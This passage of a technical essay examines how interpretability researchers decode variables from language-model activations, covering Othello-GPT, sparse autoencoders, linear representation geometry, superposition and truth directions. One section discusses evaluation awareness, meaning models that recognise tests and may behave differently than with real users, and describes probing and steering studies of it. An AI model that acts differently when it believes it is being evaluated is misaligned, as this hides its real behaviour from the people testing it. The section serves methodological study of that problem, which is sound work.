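$$c = m\,t,$$

with +1 for black. If the network holds $m$ and $t$ along separate directions and the two are independent, colour is like $ab$ at layer 1 of the toy network, out of reach of a linear decoder but not of one that can multiply.

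The 75% score fits this account. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a decoder that found every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%. The linear decoders may therefore have learned which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious labels for this network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. With these labels, the network can use one rule for both players, but with colours it would need two. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves.

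Choosing the wrong variable can therefore make a linear encoding look nonlinear. Before reporting a nonlinear encoding, a researcher should try combining her variable with others available in the task, such as whose turn it is.

Interventions did not reveal the mistake. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear decoder output the opposite colour for a disc, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board. In a comparison by Nanda and colleagues, this method left an average of 0.12 errors in the list of legal moves, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction left 0.10. The two results are close because the player to move is fixed in any one position, so flipping a disc from black to white also flips it between mine and yours, and both descriptions predict the same new moves.

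Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as encoding distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, and they suggest that the natural choice may be subjective. This seems too pessimistic when a researcher can see how later layers use the activation. If they divide by it, as Newton's law divides by squared distance, she has a reason to say the neuron encodes squared distance. But redefinition needs some limit, since any nonlinear encoding becomes linear if the variable is defined as the output of the nonlinear decoder. A reasonable rule is that someone must be able to work out the variable's value from the input alone. "Mine" meets this rule because anyone with the list of moves can replay the game.

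The right variable may also change with the inputs. In the second half of the game, the network often correctly predicted all the legal moves at a layer before the one where decoders could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut at this stage, because few squares are still empty and a move to any of them is likely to be legal. Editing the board representation still changed the network's late-game predictions, so the shortcut, if there is one, works alongside that representation.

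### Two variables that usually agree

In Othello, the colour labels match the ownership labels only when black is to move, about half the time, so the wrong choice scored poorly, which gave a reason to check it. The wrong variable can still score well if it agrees with the right one on most inputs, as colour does with ripeness in the apple example.

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are binary variables, that each takes each of its values on half the inputs, and that they agree on 95% of inputs. A decoder that reads only $B$ is right about $A$ whenever the two agree, so it scores 95%. If the researcher then collects inputs on which the two are independent, its accuracy on $A$ becomes

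$$P(A=B) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12 ,$$

which is what a coin toss would achieve.

In a test set of 1,000 inputs from the original data, the variables disagree on only 50. When scored on $A$, a decoder that reads $A$ perfectly gets all 50 right, and one that reads $B$ perfectly gets all 50 wrong. Both get the other 950 right, so researchers should report the score on the 50 separately. The overall score is even harder to interpret when decoders make mistakes. If a decoder gets $B$ right 90% of the time, whether or not the variables agree, its accuracy on $A$ is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$. A researcher could easily take that score for a slightly noisy reading of $A$.

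A decoder that fails on the balanced inputs has learned the wrong variable, but the activation may still contain the right one. To find out, the researcher has to fit a new decoder on inputs where $A$ and $B$ are independent.

### "This is a test"

This confound matters most for claims that a language model can tell when it is being tested. Safety researchers test models before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with ordinary users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

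To look for evaluation awareness inside a model, researchers usually fit a linear decoder that separates benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, which users' messages lack. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four sets of prompts to separate layout from whether a prompt comes from a test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first set came from three standard benchmarks and the second from a collection of user chats. For the third, another language model rewrote users' messages in benchmark layout. The fourth consisted of the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which are free-form text but come from a test.

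The "usual decoder" was fitted only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary users' messages, and the "balanced decoder" was fitted on examples from all four sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each decoder classified as evaluation, using activations at the last token in layer 24.

| Prompts | Usual decoder | Balanced decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
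| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With equal weight on each row, the usual decoder is right about 51% of the time, almost exactly what the calculation above predicts for a decoder that reads only the layout. Devbunova also ruled out length and tone as explanations. The two original sets had matching lengths, and almost all of the users' messages were still classified as deployment after being rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout.

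The balanced decoder is right about 98% of the time, and Devbunova takes this to show that a decoder can learn the evaluation context when layout no longer reveals it. The design doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because all the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, began as messages from one chat collection, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. A decoder could do just as well by detecting the typical topics of that collection. The opening line of a dialogue also need not contain any sign that it comes from a test. The same decoder classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, which would be surprising if it detected tests.

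In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open models to classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluation or deployment. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The best model had reached 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. On these prompts the best reached only 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so much of what looked like recognition of tests was recognition of their layout.

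Decoders did better in another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, who fitted them on questions from a benchmark of situational awareness. Some questions were set in deployment and others under the developer's oversight. The researchers then tested the decoders on reworded versions of held-out questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. This is good evidence that the decoders did not depend on the exact wording. But rewording a question keeps its meaning, so the decoders may still have relied on a difference in subject matter between the two groups.

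Heidari and colleagues built their decoder from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They took the average difference between the activations as their direction. In each of six models, at the best layer, this direction separated users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Layout alone is a less likely explanation because both prompts in a pair had the same layout, but the direction could encode that the speaker is an AI or that the text mentions evaluation. The prompts used for scoring also came from two different datasets again.

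No dataset can isolate the fact of being tested, because a model's activations are the same, apart from numerical noise, whether a tester or a user sends it a given text. The activations can encode at most an estimate, based on cues in the text, that the situation is a test. That estimate can be wrong even if it rests on a legitimate cue, and layout may be one. So when the usual decoder outputs "evaluation" for a user's message in benchmark layout, the activations may encode a mistaken estimate that the model is being tested, or they may correctly encode the layout. Deciding between these interpretations requires some view of what makes an activation represent one thing rather than another.

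### What could fix the content

On one view, an activation represents whatever it carries information about. Jerry Fodor raised a problem for this view, which he called the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren illustrate it with a horse. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when its owner sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We want to say that the state represents a dog and is mistaken this time. But it carries information about "dog, or horse in poor light" at least as well as about "dog", and if that is what it represents, it is not mistaken. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on Fred Dretske's influential account of information, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing something is just carrying information about it, this leaves no room for error.

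Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for representation in language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. The activation must carry information about the variable, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the variable. Othello-GPT meets all three for disc ownership. Decoders can recover ownership from the activations, and editing the ownership encoded there changes the predicted moves. The edited activations also misrepresent the game, since they encode a board that it never reached, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on that board.

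*Representation in large language models* rejects both the third criterion and the restriction to a particular task. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not mention error. That may be right about whether something is a representation at all. But errors are very useful for choosing between two possible contents, because they are the cases in which the rival variables take different values.

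How later layers use the "evaluation" direction can settle some of these cases. If they use it to prepare to answer with a letter, its content is closer to the layout; if they use it to change how the model treats a harmful request, its content is closer to the kind of situation. Nayan and colleagues pushed activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along such a direction at three layers. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. This counts against the view that the direction represents only the layout.

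Surprisingly, however, pushing towards "evaluation" made the model comply more. In a separate experiment, telling models that a grader would assess their answer made them comply less on average, while calling the situation hypothetical made some models comply more. The direction may therefore encode something like "none of this is real" rather than "I am being graded". The two experiments differ too much to show which reading is right, but a researcher could test this directly using prompts that are hypothetical and ungraded, or real and graded.

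Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, follow Shea and others in tying content to a state's causal role, its causes and effects. To describe that role, they compare the network $\mathcal{L}$ with a simpler model $\mathcal{H}$ whose variables have names. They need a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model and a map $\omega$ between interventions on the two, such that for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

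$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

If the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result into the terms of the simple model, she must get the same answer as if she had translated the change first and then run the simple model. When the answers match, part of the network plays the role of a named variable in the simple model, which is a reason to say that this part has that variable's content.

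But a network can match more than one simple model. Take a circuit that checks whether its first two inputs match, then whether its last two match, and finally whether those two answers agree. Its middle stage seems to hold "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". The middle stage of a second circuit holds "the first pair matches" and the final answer, which is then copied to the output. Geiger and colleagues show that a reversible translation turns one circuit into the other, because the second pair matches exactly when the two values in the second circuit's middle stage are equal. If the interventions are translated too, both circuits give the same results. So causal role alone doesn't settle whether the middle stage holds a fact about the second pair or the final answer.

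Othello has the same structure. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert ownership into colour and back, so the two descriptions fit equally well if we put no limit on the translation. Ownership fits better only if we require each variable to lie along its own direction. We therefore choose content and format partly together, and anyone making a claim about one should state what they assume about the other. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on the translation may allow too many claims about representation.

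Some rival variables cannot be ruled out by any experiment. In a legal game, a disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when a complicated condition on the list of moves holds. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, so its activations may be about those lists rather than the discs. No input or intervention could separate the two, because they never differ. Asking what function training gave the state, a response from the theories that Landau and Keren review, does not settle the question either, because tracking the discs and tracking that condition would have worked equally well in training. For most purposes, a researcher can treat such variables as one and say which rivals her experiments did exclude.

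### Labels written after the fact

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher gets the encoding first and names the variable afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each direction has a latent, a number that measures how much of that direction the activation contains. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is highest and writes a short description. The best-known label is "the Golden Gate Bridge", for a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues report that raising this latent made the model write about the bridge, which supports the label with evidence about how the model uses the latent.

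Most labels have less evidence behind them. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent can fit its description well without the network using it. The description is also tested only on texts where the latent is active, which doesn't show how many matching texts the latent misses. Suppose a latent labelled "dogs" is active on 100 texts in a collection, and 90 of these mention a dog, but 300 texts in the collection do. Judged by the active texts, the label looks 90% right, yet the latent misses 210 of the 300 texts that mention dogs, so it would fail as an encoding of the variable "the text mentions a dog".

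The missing texts may belong to other latents. A larger dictionary can split one latent into several, such as separate latents for puppies, guide dogs and breeds. Williams and colleagues note that the number of pieces depends on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers have no principled way to decide between the results. They question whether there is one correct division, and recommend choosing whichever best serves the purpose. That is sensible for building explanations, but it means that a split can't show that the network itself distinguishes breeds. To test that, a researcher should fit a decoder for breed and then check whether later computation depends on the decoded information.

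Training twice with different random seeds can also give different dictionaries, which Shi and colleagues list among the documented failures of these methods. If a latent for dogs appears in one run and has no counterpart in the next, its label describes the run as much as the network, so a claim should specify the dictionary and whether the latent recurs across runs. Shi and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A label should therefore score better than labels from such a nearly random dictionary.

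Nayan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine their evaluation direction in a small Gemma model. They found formatting features and no clean latent for awareness of being tested, a result they treat as exploratory. Labels other than "formatting" might also fit these features, and Devbunova's four sets of prompts could test this. A latent for benchmark layout should be active on users' messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions and inactive on the free-form opening lines of benchmark dialogues.

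## Format: neurons, directions and subspaces

After choosing a variable, a researcher has to say how the network's activations encode its values. The two choices depend on each other. In Othello-GPT, for example, the ownership of a disc has a linear format but its colour does not. Most claims about format name a neuron, a direction, a subspace or a pattern spread over many neurons. Many also use the word "linear", which has at least three meanings that need different evidence.

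### Four formats

The activation is a list of $d$ numbers, $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$. The narrowest claim is that a single neuron's value, $h_i$, encodes the variable. If the variable is the subject's grammatical number, $h_i$ might be near 0 for a singular subject and near 1 for a plural one.

A direction allows a weighted sum. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, the activation's value along it is

$$u^{\top}h = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2 + \dots + u_dh_d .$$

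A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A $k$-dimensional subspace needs $k$ directions. If they are perpendicular and form the columns of a matrix $U$, the activation $h$ has coordinates $U^{\top}h$ in the subspace, and its component there is $UU^{\top}h$. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) examines the hypothesis that all the information about a concept such as verbal number lies in one linear subspace. If that is right, subtracting $UU^{\top}h$ from the activation should remove everything that distinguishes "The keys to the old cabinet" from "The key to the old cabinet". In the paper's experiments, removing a subspace erased most of the information about verbal number.

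In a distributed pattern, a change in the variable alters many neurons slightly. The pattern is still a direction or subspace, but with many non-zero weights. For a direction of length 1, $1/\sum_i u_i^4$ gives a rough count of the neurons involved. It equals 1 for a single neuron and $d$ when all the weights have the same size. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, a step of length 1 along a direction with weights of equal size would change each number by only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, so a researcher who looked at one neuron at a time could easily miss it.

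Whether a pattern looks distributed depends on the coordinates. Shi and colleagues describe two features that each lie along the axis of one neuron. After a 45° rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A claim about neurons therefore adds to a claim about directions only where the network treats neurons individually, as an MLP does when it applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Layers read from the residual stream through matrices that can mix its axes freely, so there is less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

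### Three meanings of "linear"

In the table, $z$ is the value of the variable, $a_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ adds to the activation, and $b$ and $c$ are constants.

| Meaning | Statement | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $h = b + \sum_i z_i a_i$ | Changing one variable always adds the same vector, scaled by the size of the change. |
| Linearly decodable | $w^{\top}h + c \approx z$ | A linear decoder scores well on new inputs. |
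| One-dimensional | One direction carries all the information about $z$. | After removal of that direction, a newly fitted decoder does no better than a constant guess. |

A variable can be linearly decodable without being additive. For example, going from "key" to "keys" might change an activation by $(1, 3)$, while going from "child" to "children" changes it by $(1, -3)$. A decoder that reads the first coordinate separates singular from plural perfectly. But adding the average change, $(1, 0)$, takes neither singular word to its plural, and no other single vector works for both words.

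This matters for steering, which relies on additivity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable where the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. It would not have been possible to tell from a decoder's score alone how well the differences agreed.

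A variable can also be additive and linearly decodable but need more than one dimension. The position of a place needs two, one for latitude and one for longitude, and days of the week arranged in a circle also need two. A linear decoder with a single output can't show how many dimensions a variable needs, because it always reads along one direction, even when other directions carry the same information.

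### Park and colleagues' three versions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to connect several of these ideas. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, and Park and colleagues illustrate three versions of the hypothesis with examples:

- In the subspace version, the difference between "man" and "woman" lies along the same line as the difference between "king" and "queen".
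- In the measurement version, a weighted sum of an activation gives the log-odds that the text is in French rather than English.
- In the intervention version, adding a vector to the activation for "He is the" changes the likely next word from "king" to "queen".

The versions concern two different sets of vectors. In its last step, a language model takes the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ and compares it with a learned output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$:

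$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big).$$

Park and colleagues prove that a concept's direction among the output vectors corresponds to the weights of a linear decoder, and that its direction among the activations corresponds to a steering vector. They wanted one geometry to cover both kinds of direction.

Ordinary angles can't provide it, because they can change without any change in the model's behaviour. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the transformation. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $\gamma_0$, and replace $\gamma(y)$ with $A(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$. The new product is

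$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)^{\top}A\big(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0\big) = \lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y) - \lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma_0 .$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. But the angle between the directions for gender and language may now be quite different.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles, on the basis of meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king" can become "queen", "roi" or "reine". Under the causal inner product, any two causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it from $\Sigma_\gamma$, the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary:

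$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}v .$$

Equivalently, one can "whiten" the vectors by multiplying each by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$ and then use ordinary angles. Whitening stretches and rotates the space so that the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster by Park and colleagues, finds a concept's direction by averaging the difference between output vectors over all the word pairs and rescaling the result.

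Lee and colleagues report that tests on Llama 2 7B found linear directions for gender, translation, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. The directions of causally separable concepts were close to perpendicular, as the theory requires.

### Why near-perpendicular directions prove little

Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that the overlap between a random unit vector and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or an angle of about 89°. Two meaningless directions would therefore pass the same test of perpendicularity as the directions for gender and language.

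Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) pressed this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and extended it to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park and colleagues. The follow-up covers concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It gives each one a vector, represents a category as a polytope (a solid with flat faces) and tests the theory on more than 900 concepts. Golechha and colleagues found the same perpendicular directions and polytopes practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

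One prediction for hierarchies is that the step from "animal" to "mammal", $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$, is perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. A control experiment puts a random vector $r$ in place of $v_{\text{animal}}$. But then

$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - r)^{\top}r = v_{\text{mammal}}^{\top}r - \lVert r\rVert^2 \approx -\lVert r\rVert^2 ,$$

because $v_{\text{mammal}}$ and $r$ barely overlap. The control fails the test whatever the network has learned, so Lee and colleagues see little in the contrast between it and the real concepts.

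The objection removes most of the support that small cosines seemed to provide, though it doesn't affect Park and colleagues' theorems. Large cosines are more informative because they rarely occur by chance in thousands of dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* computes the causal inner product for every pair of concepts under study and treats structured departures from zero as a sign that two concepts remain associated.

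### Which changes of coordinates a claim survives

The dispute about angles is one case of a wider problem. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies a space, a procedure, a predicate and an equivalence group. The space determines what kind of object the claim is about, such as a vector, a line or a plane. The procedure produces that object from activations, and the predicate is what the researcher asserts about it. The equivalence group is the set of coordinate changes that the researcher regards as mere redescription.

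In the claim "In layer 5, the direction for grammatical number is perpendicular to the direction for tense", the object is a pair of lines, the procedure for finding them might be to subtract class averages, and the predicate is "perpendicular". Rotating the whole activation space leaves the claim true, but stretching one axis may make it false, so the group of transformations that preserve the claim can't include stretches.

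Yao and colleagues compare three groups of changes of the form $h' = Ah + t$, where $t$ shifts every activation by the same amount.

| Group | Allowed $A$ | A claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix | "The activations span a two-dimensional subspace." |
| Similarity | Rotation or reflection, with uniform scaling | "The two directions are perpendicular." |
| Isometry | Rotation or reflection only | "A displacement of length 4 reverses the answer." |

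Other things being equal, a claim that stays true under a larger group of transformations is stronger, because it depends less on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

An attention head uses its queries and keys only through the product $q^{\top}k$. Multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every attention score unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys. A claim that the keys for two tokens point in similar directions is therefore about one set of weights, and it could be false for another set that computes the same function. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject claims about angles there.

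Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a single trained network are real facts about that network. They ask only that anyone who attributes such angles to something more general first show that the angles recur across random seeds and training runs.

### Decoder weights and displacements

The weights of a decoder and the displacement from one class to another are both lists of $d$ numbers, and papers often call either one "the direction" of a feature. But when the coordinates change to $h' = Ah$, a displacement $v$ between two activations becomes $Av$, while decoder weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings.

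A small example shows how far apart they can be. Let an activation have two numbers. The singular and plural classes are equally common, and their averages differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both numbers vary with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If this variation follows a normal distribution, the best linear decoder has weights proportional to

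$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second number has the same average in both classes, so alone it is no help in telling singular from plural. It does predict much of the noise in the first number, and the decoder subtracts that part. This reduces the standard deviation of the reading from 1 to 0.6 and raises the accuracy from 69% to 80%. The cosine between the weights and the displacement is

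$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.78 ,$$

an angle of almost 39°.

If the researcher steers with $(1, -0.8)$ because it gave the best decoder, she lowers the second number by 0.8, although the classes do not differ there. The decoder's reading, $h_1 - 0.8h_2$, rises by 1.64, while the average difference between the classes on that reading is only 1. She would do better to read with the decoder's weights and steer with the difference in averages.

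Even the cosine of 0.78 depends on the units. If she records the second number on a scale ten times as large, the displacement is still $(1, 0)$, but the weights become $(1, -0.08)$ and the cosine rises to 0.997. In whitened coordinates, where the noise has equal variance in every direction, the two vectors point exactly the same way. An inner product can link measurement to intervention in this way, though Park and colleagues' version uses the spread of the output vectors rather than the noise within a class. This also gives one reason why the five methods that Tigges and colleagues used to look for a sentiment direction returned similar but not identical answers.

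A study can use the same vector in different roles. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues' work on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues subtract average activations to get a vector and add it at its original length, so both its length and its direction matter. They also rescale the vector and remove the activation's component along it, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions work, and together they serve as evidence for "a single refusal direction". Yao and colleagues argue that this conclusion is stronger than either result establishes, because adding the vector tests a displacement, while removing the component tests a line.

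### More features than dimensions

A layer with $d$ numbers can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap, and some decoder can still recover the features to a stated tolerance.

The smallest case is the earlier network from Shi and colleagues that stores two features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, from which a ReLU recovers rare features well and a linear decoder does not. The encoding is additive by construction, and the linear decoder's limit follows from the variances. The features are independent and have the same variance $V$, so $h$ has variance $2V$, and its covariance with $f_1$ is $V$. The best linear $R^2$ is the squared correlation,

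$$\frac{V^2}{V\cdot 2V} = \frac12 .$$

If each feature appears in 5% of inputs, the ReLU's total squared error over both features is 0.005. A network that instead stored $f_1$ perfectly and always output 0 for $f_2$ would have an error of 0.05, ten times as large.

Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When only one is active, with value $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. When all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can tell this case from the one where none is active.

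Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out what linear reading costs in general. Their activations are additive, $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, and a linear decoder reads feature $i$ with a vector $b_i$:

$$b_i^{\top}h = z_i\,b_i^{\top}a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,b_i^{\top}a_j .$$

The last sum is interference from other features. Suppose there are $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are non-zero at once. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for every feature to be recoverable within a fixed error $\epsilon$, whichever features are non-zero. In the table, $O$ marks a number of dimensions that is sufficient and $\Omega$ a number that is necessary, both up to constant factors that may depend on $\epsilon$.

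| Decoder | Width |
|---|---|
| Non-linear | $O\big(k\log(m/k)\big)$ is enough |
| Linear | $O\big(k^2\log m\big)$ is enough |
| Linear | $\Omega\big(\tfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)\big)$ is necessary |

The first row is a classical result about recovering sparse signals. Garg and colleagues show that $k^2\log m$ is enough for linear decoders by using random vectors for the features. In a wide enough layer, any two of these vectors overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$, so $k$ active features add less than $\epsilon$ of interference. For the lower bound, they show that if the layer is too narrow, at least one decoder picks up interference from $k$ features that all shift its reading in the same direction.

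For a million features with ten active at a time and an error below 0.5, the random vectors in their construction have at least an even chance of working in about 22,700 dimensions. A trillion features would need only about twice as many dimensions, while having twenty features active instead of ten would need four times as many. A cleverer construction might need fewer, but the pattern shows why sparsity matters much more than the number of features.

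Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and a non-linear output function such as a ReLU to each linear decoder does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. This is compatible with the success of the ReLU above because their proof requires correct readings for every allowed combination, while $R^2$ averages over inputs and can be high despite rare failures.

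Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's decoder and another feature's vector, so two feature vectors can overlap a great deal without interfering. For example, if "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and "happy" adds $(1, 1)$, the vectors are 45° apart, but the decoders $(1, -1)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "happy" recover both values exactly. A text with a cat value of 3 and a happy value of 2 has the activation $(5, 2)$, whose dot products with the two decoders are 3 and 2.

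In a more extreme construction by Garg and colleagues, the cosines between different features' vectors can be about 0.9, while each feature's vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own decoder. This is impossible if all the vectors must have lengths close to 1 and the errors must be small. Still, a high cosine between two features' displacements does not show that the network confuses them. Sparse autoencoders have separate weights for reading a latent and for rebuilding the activation from it. Researchers have disagreed about which set is the "true" direction, but on this account the two sets are answers to different questions.

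### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes a well-known claim that a language model represents an abstract property, truth, as a single direction. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, Marks and Tegmark found that a simple linear decoder could consistently separate true from false statements across many topics and datasets.

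A direction fitted to affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Bürger and colleagues proposed a two-dimensional repair in 2024. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$h = \mu + \tau\,g + \tau p\,s ,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $g$ is a general truth direction and $s$ is a direction whose role reverses under negation.

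To see how the failure arises, let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular. In affirmative statements $p$ is always +1, so true and false statements differ by $2(g + s)$, and a researcher might take $g + s$ as her decoder. Measured from $\mu$, its reading is

$$(g+s)^{\top}(h-\mu) = \tau\big(\lVert g\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big).$$

If $g$ has length 1 and $s$ has length 2, the reading is $5\tau$ for affirmative statements and $-3\tau$ for negated ones, so the decoder classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

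The product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false. For example, "Paris is not in Italy" is true and negated, so its $\tau p$ is −1, and "Paris is in Italy" is indeed false. This variable always agrees with truth on affirmative statements, so the failure is another case of two variables that a dataset doesn't separate. If the formula is right, truth by itself still needs only one direction, because a decoder along $g$ ignores $s$. The network uses a plane because it represents both variables, and a researcher has to include both affirmative and negated statements to find the direction that belongs to truth.

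Later studies have also found that truthfulness can be decoded linearly. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study of three sizes of Llama 2, and another in which linear decoding and steering for six properties, including truthfulness, worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. These results are consistent with both the line and the plane, and only test sets that mix affirmative and negated statements can distinguish the two.

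In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make a model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to its activations. They compared decoder weights, a difference in averages and a direction from a third method as candidates, and rescaled each vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Yao and colleagues say this makes the vector's length explicit, but note that using decoder weights as a displacement still presupposes a choice of geometry.

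### Structured content

If an activation were the sum of one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same encoding, because addition ignores order. A separate vector for each combination of word and grammatical position, such as "cats as subject", would distinguish the two sentences, but a large vocabulary and many positions would require an enormous number of unrelated vectors.

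Role–filler encodings build the combinations from parts. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, each position, or role, has a vector $r_i$, and the encoding adds up their products:

$$E = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}.$$

The product of two vectors is a table with an entry for every pair of their numbers. Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be $(1, 0)$, "dogs" $(0, 1)$, subject $(1, 0)$ and object $(0, 1)$. The two sentences then have different encodings:

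$$E_{\text{cats chase dogs}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{dogs chase cats}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the subject, a decoder multiplies $E$ by a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. Here $u = (1, 0)$, and the result is $(1, 0)$ ("cats") for the first table and $(0, 1)$ ("dogs") for the second. This linear decoding step is called unbinding, and it is exact whenever such a $u$ exists for each role.

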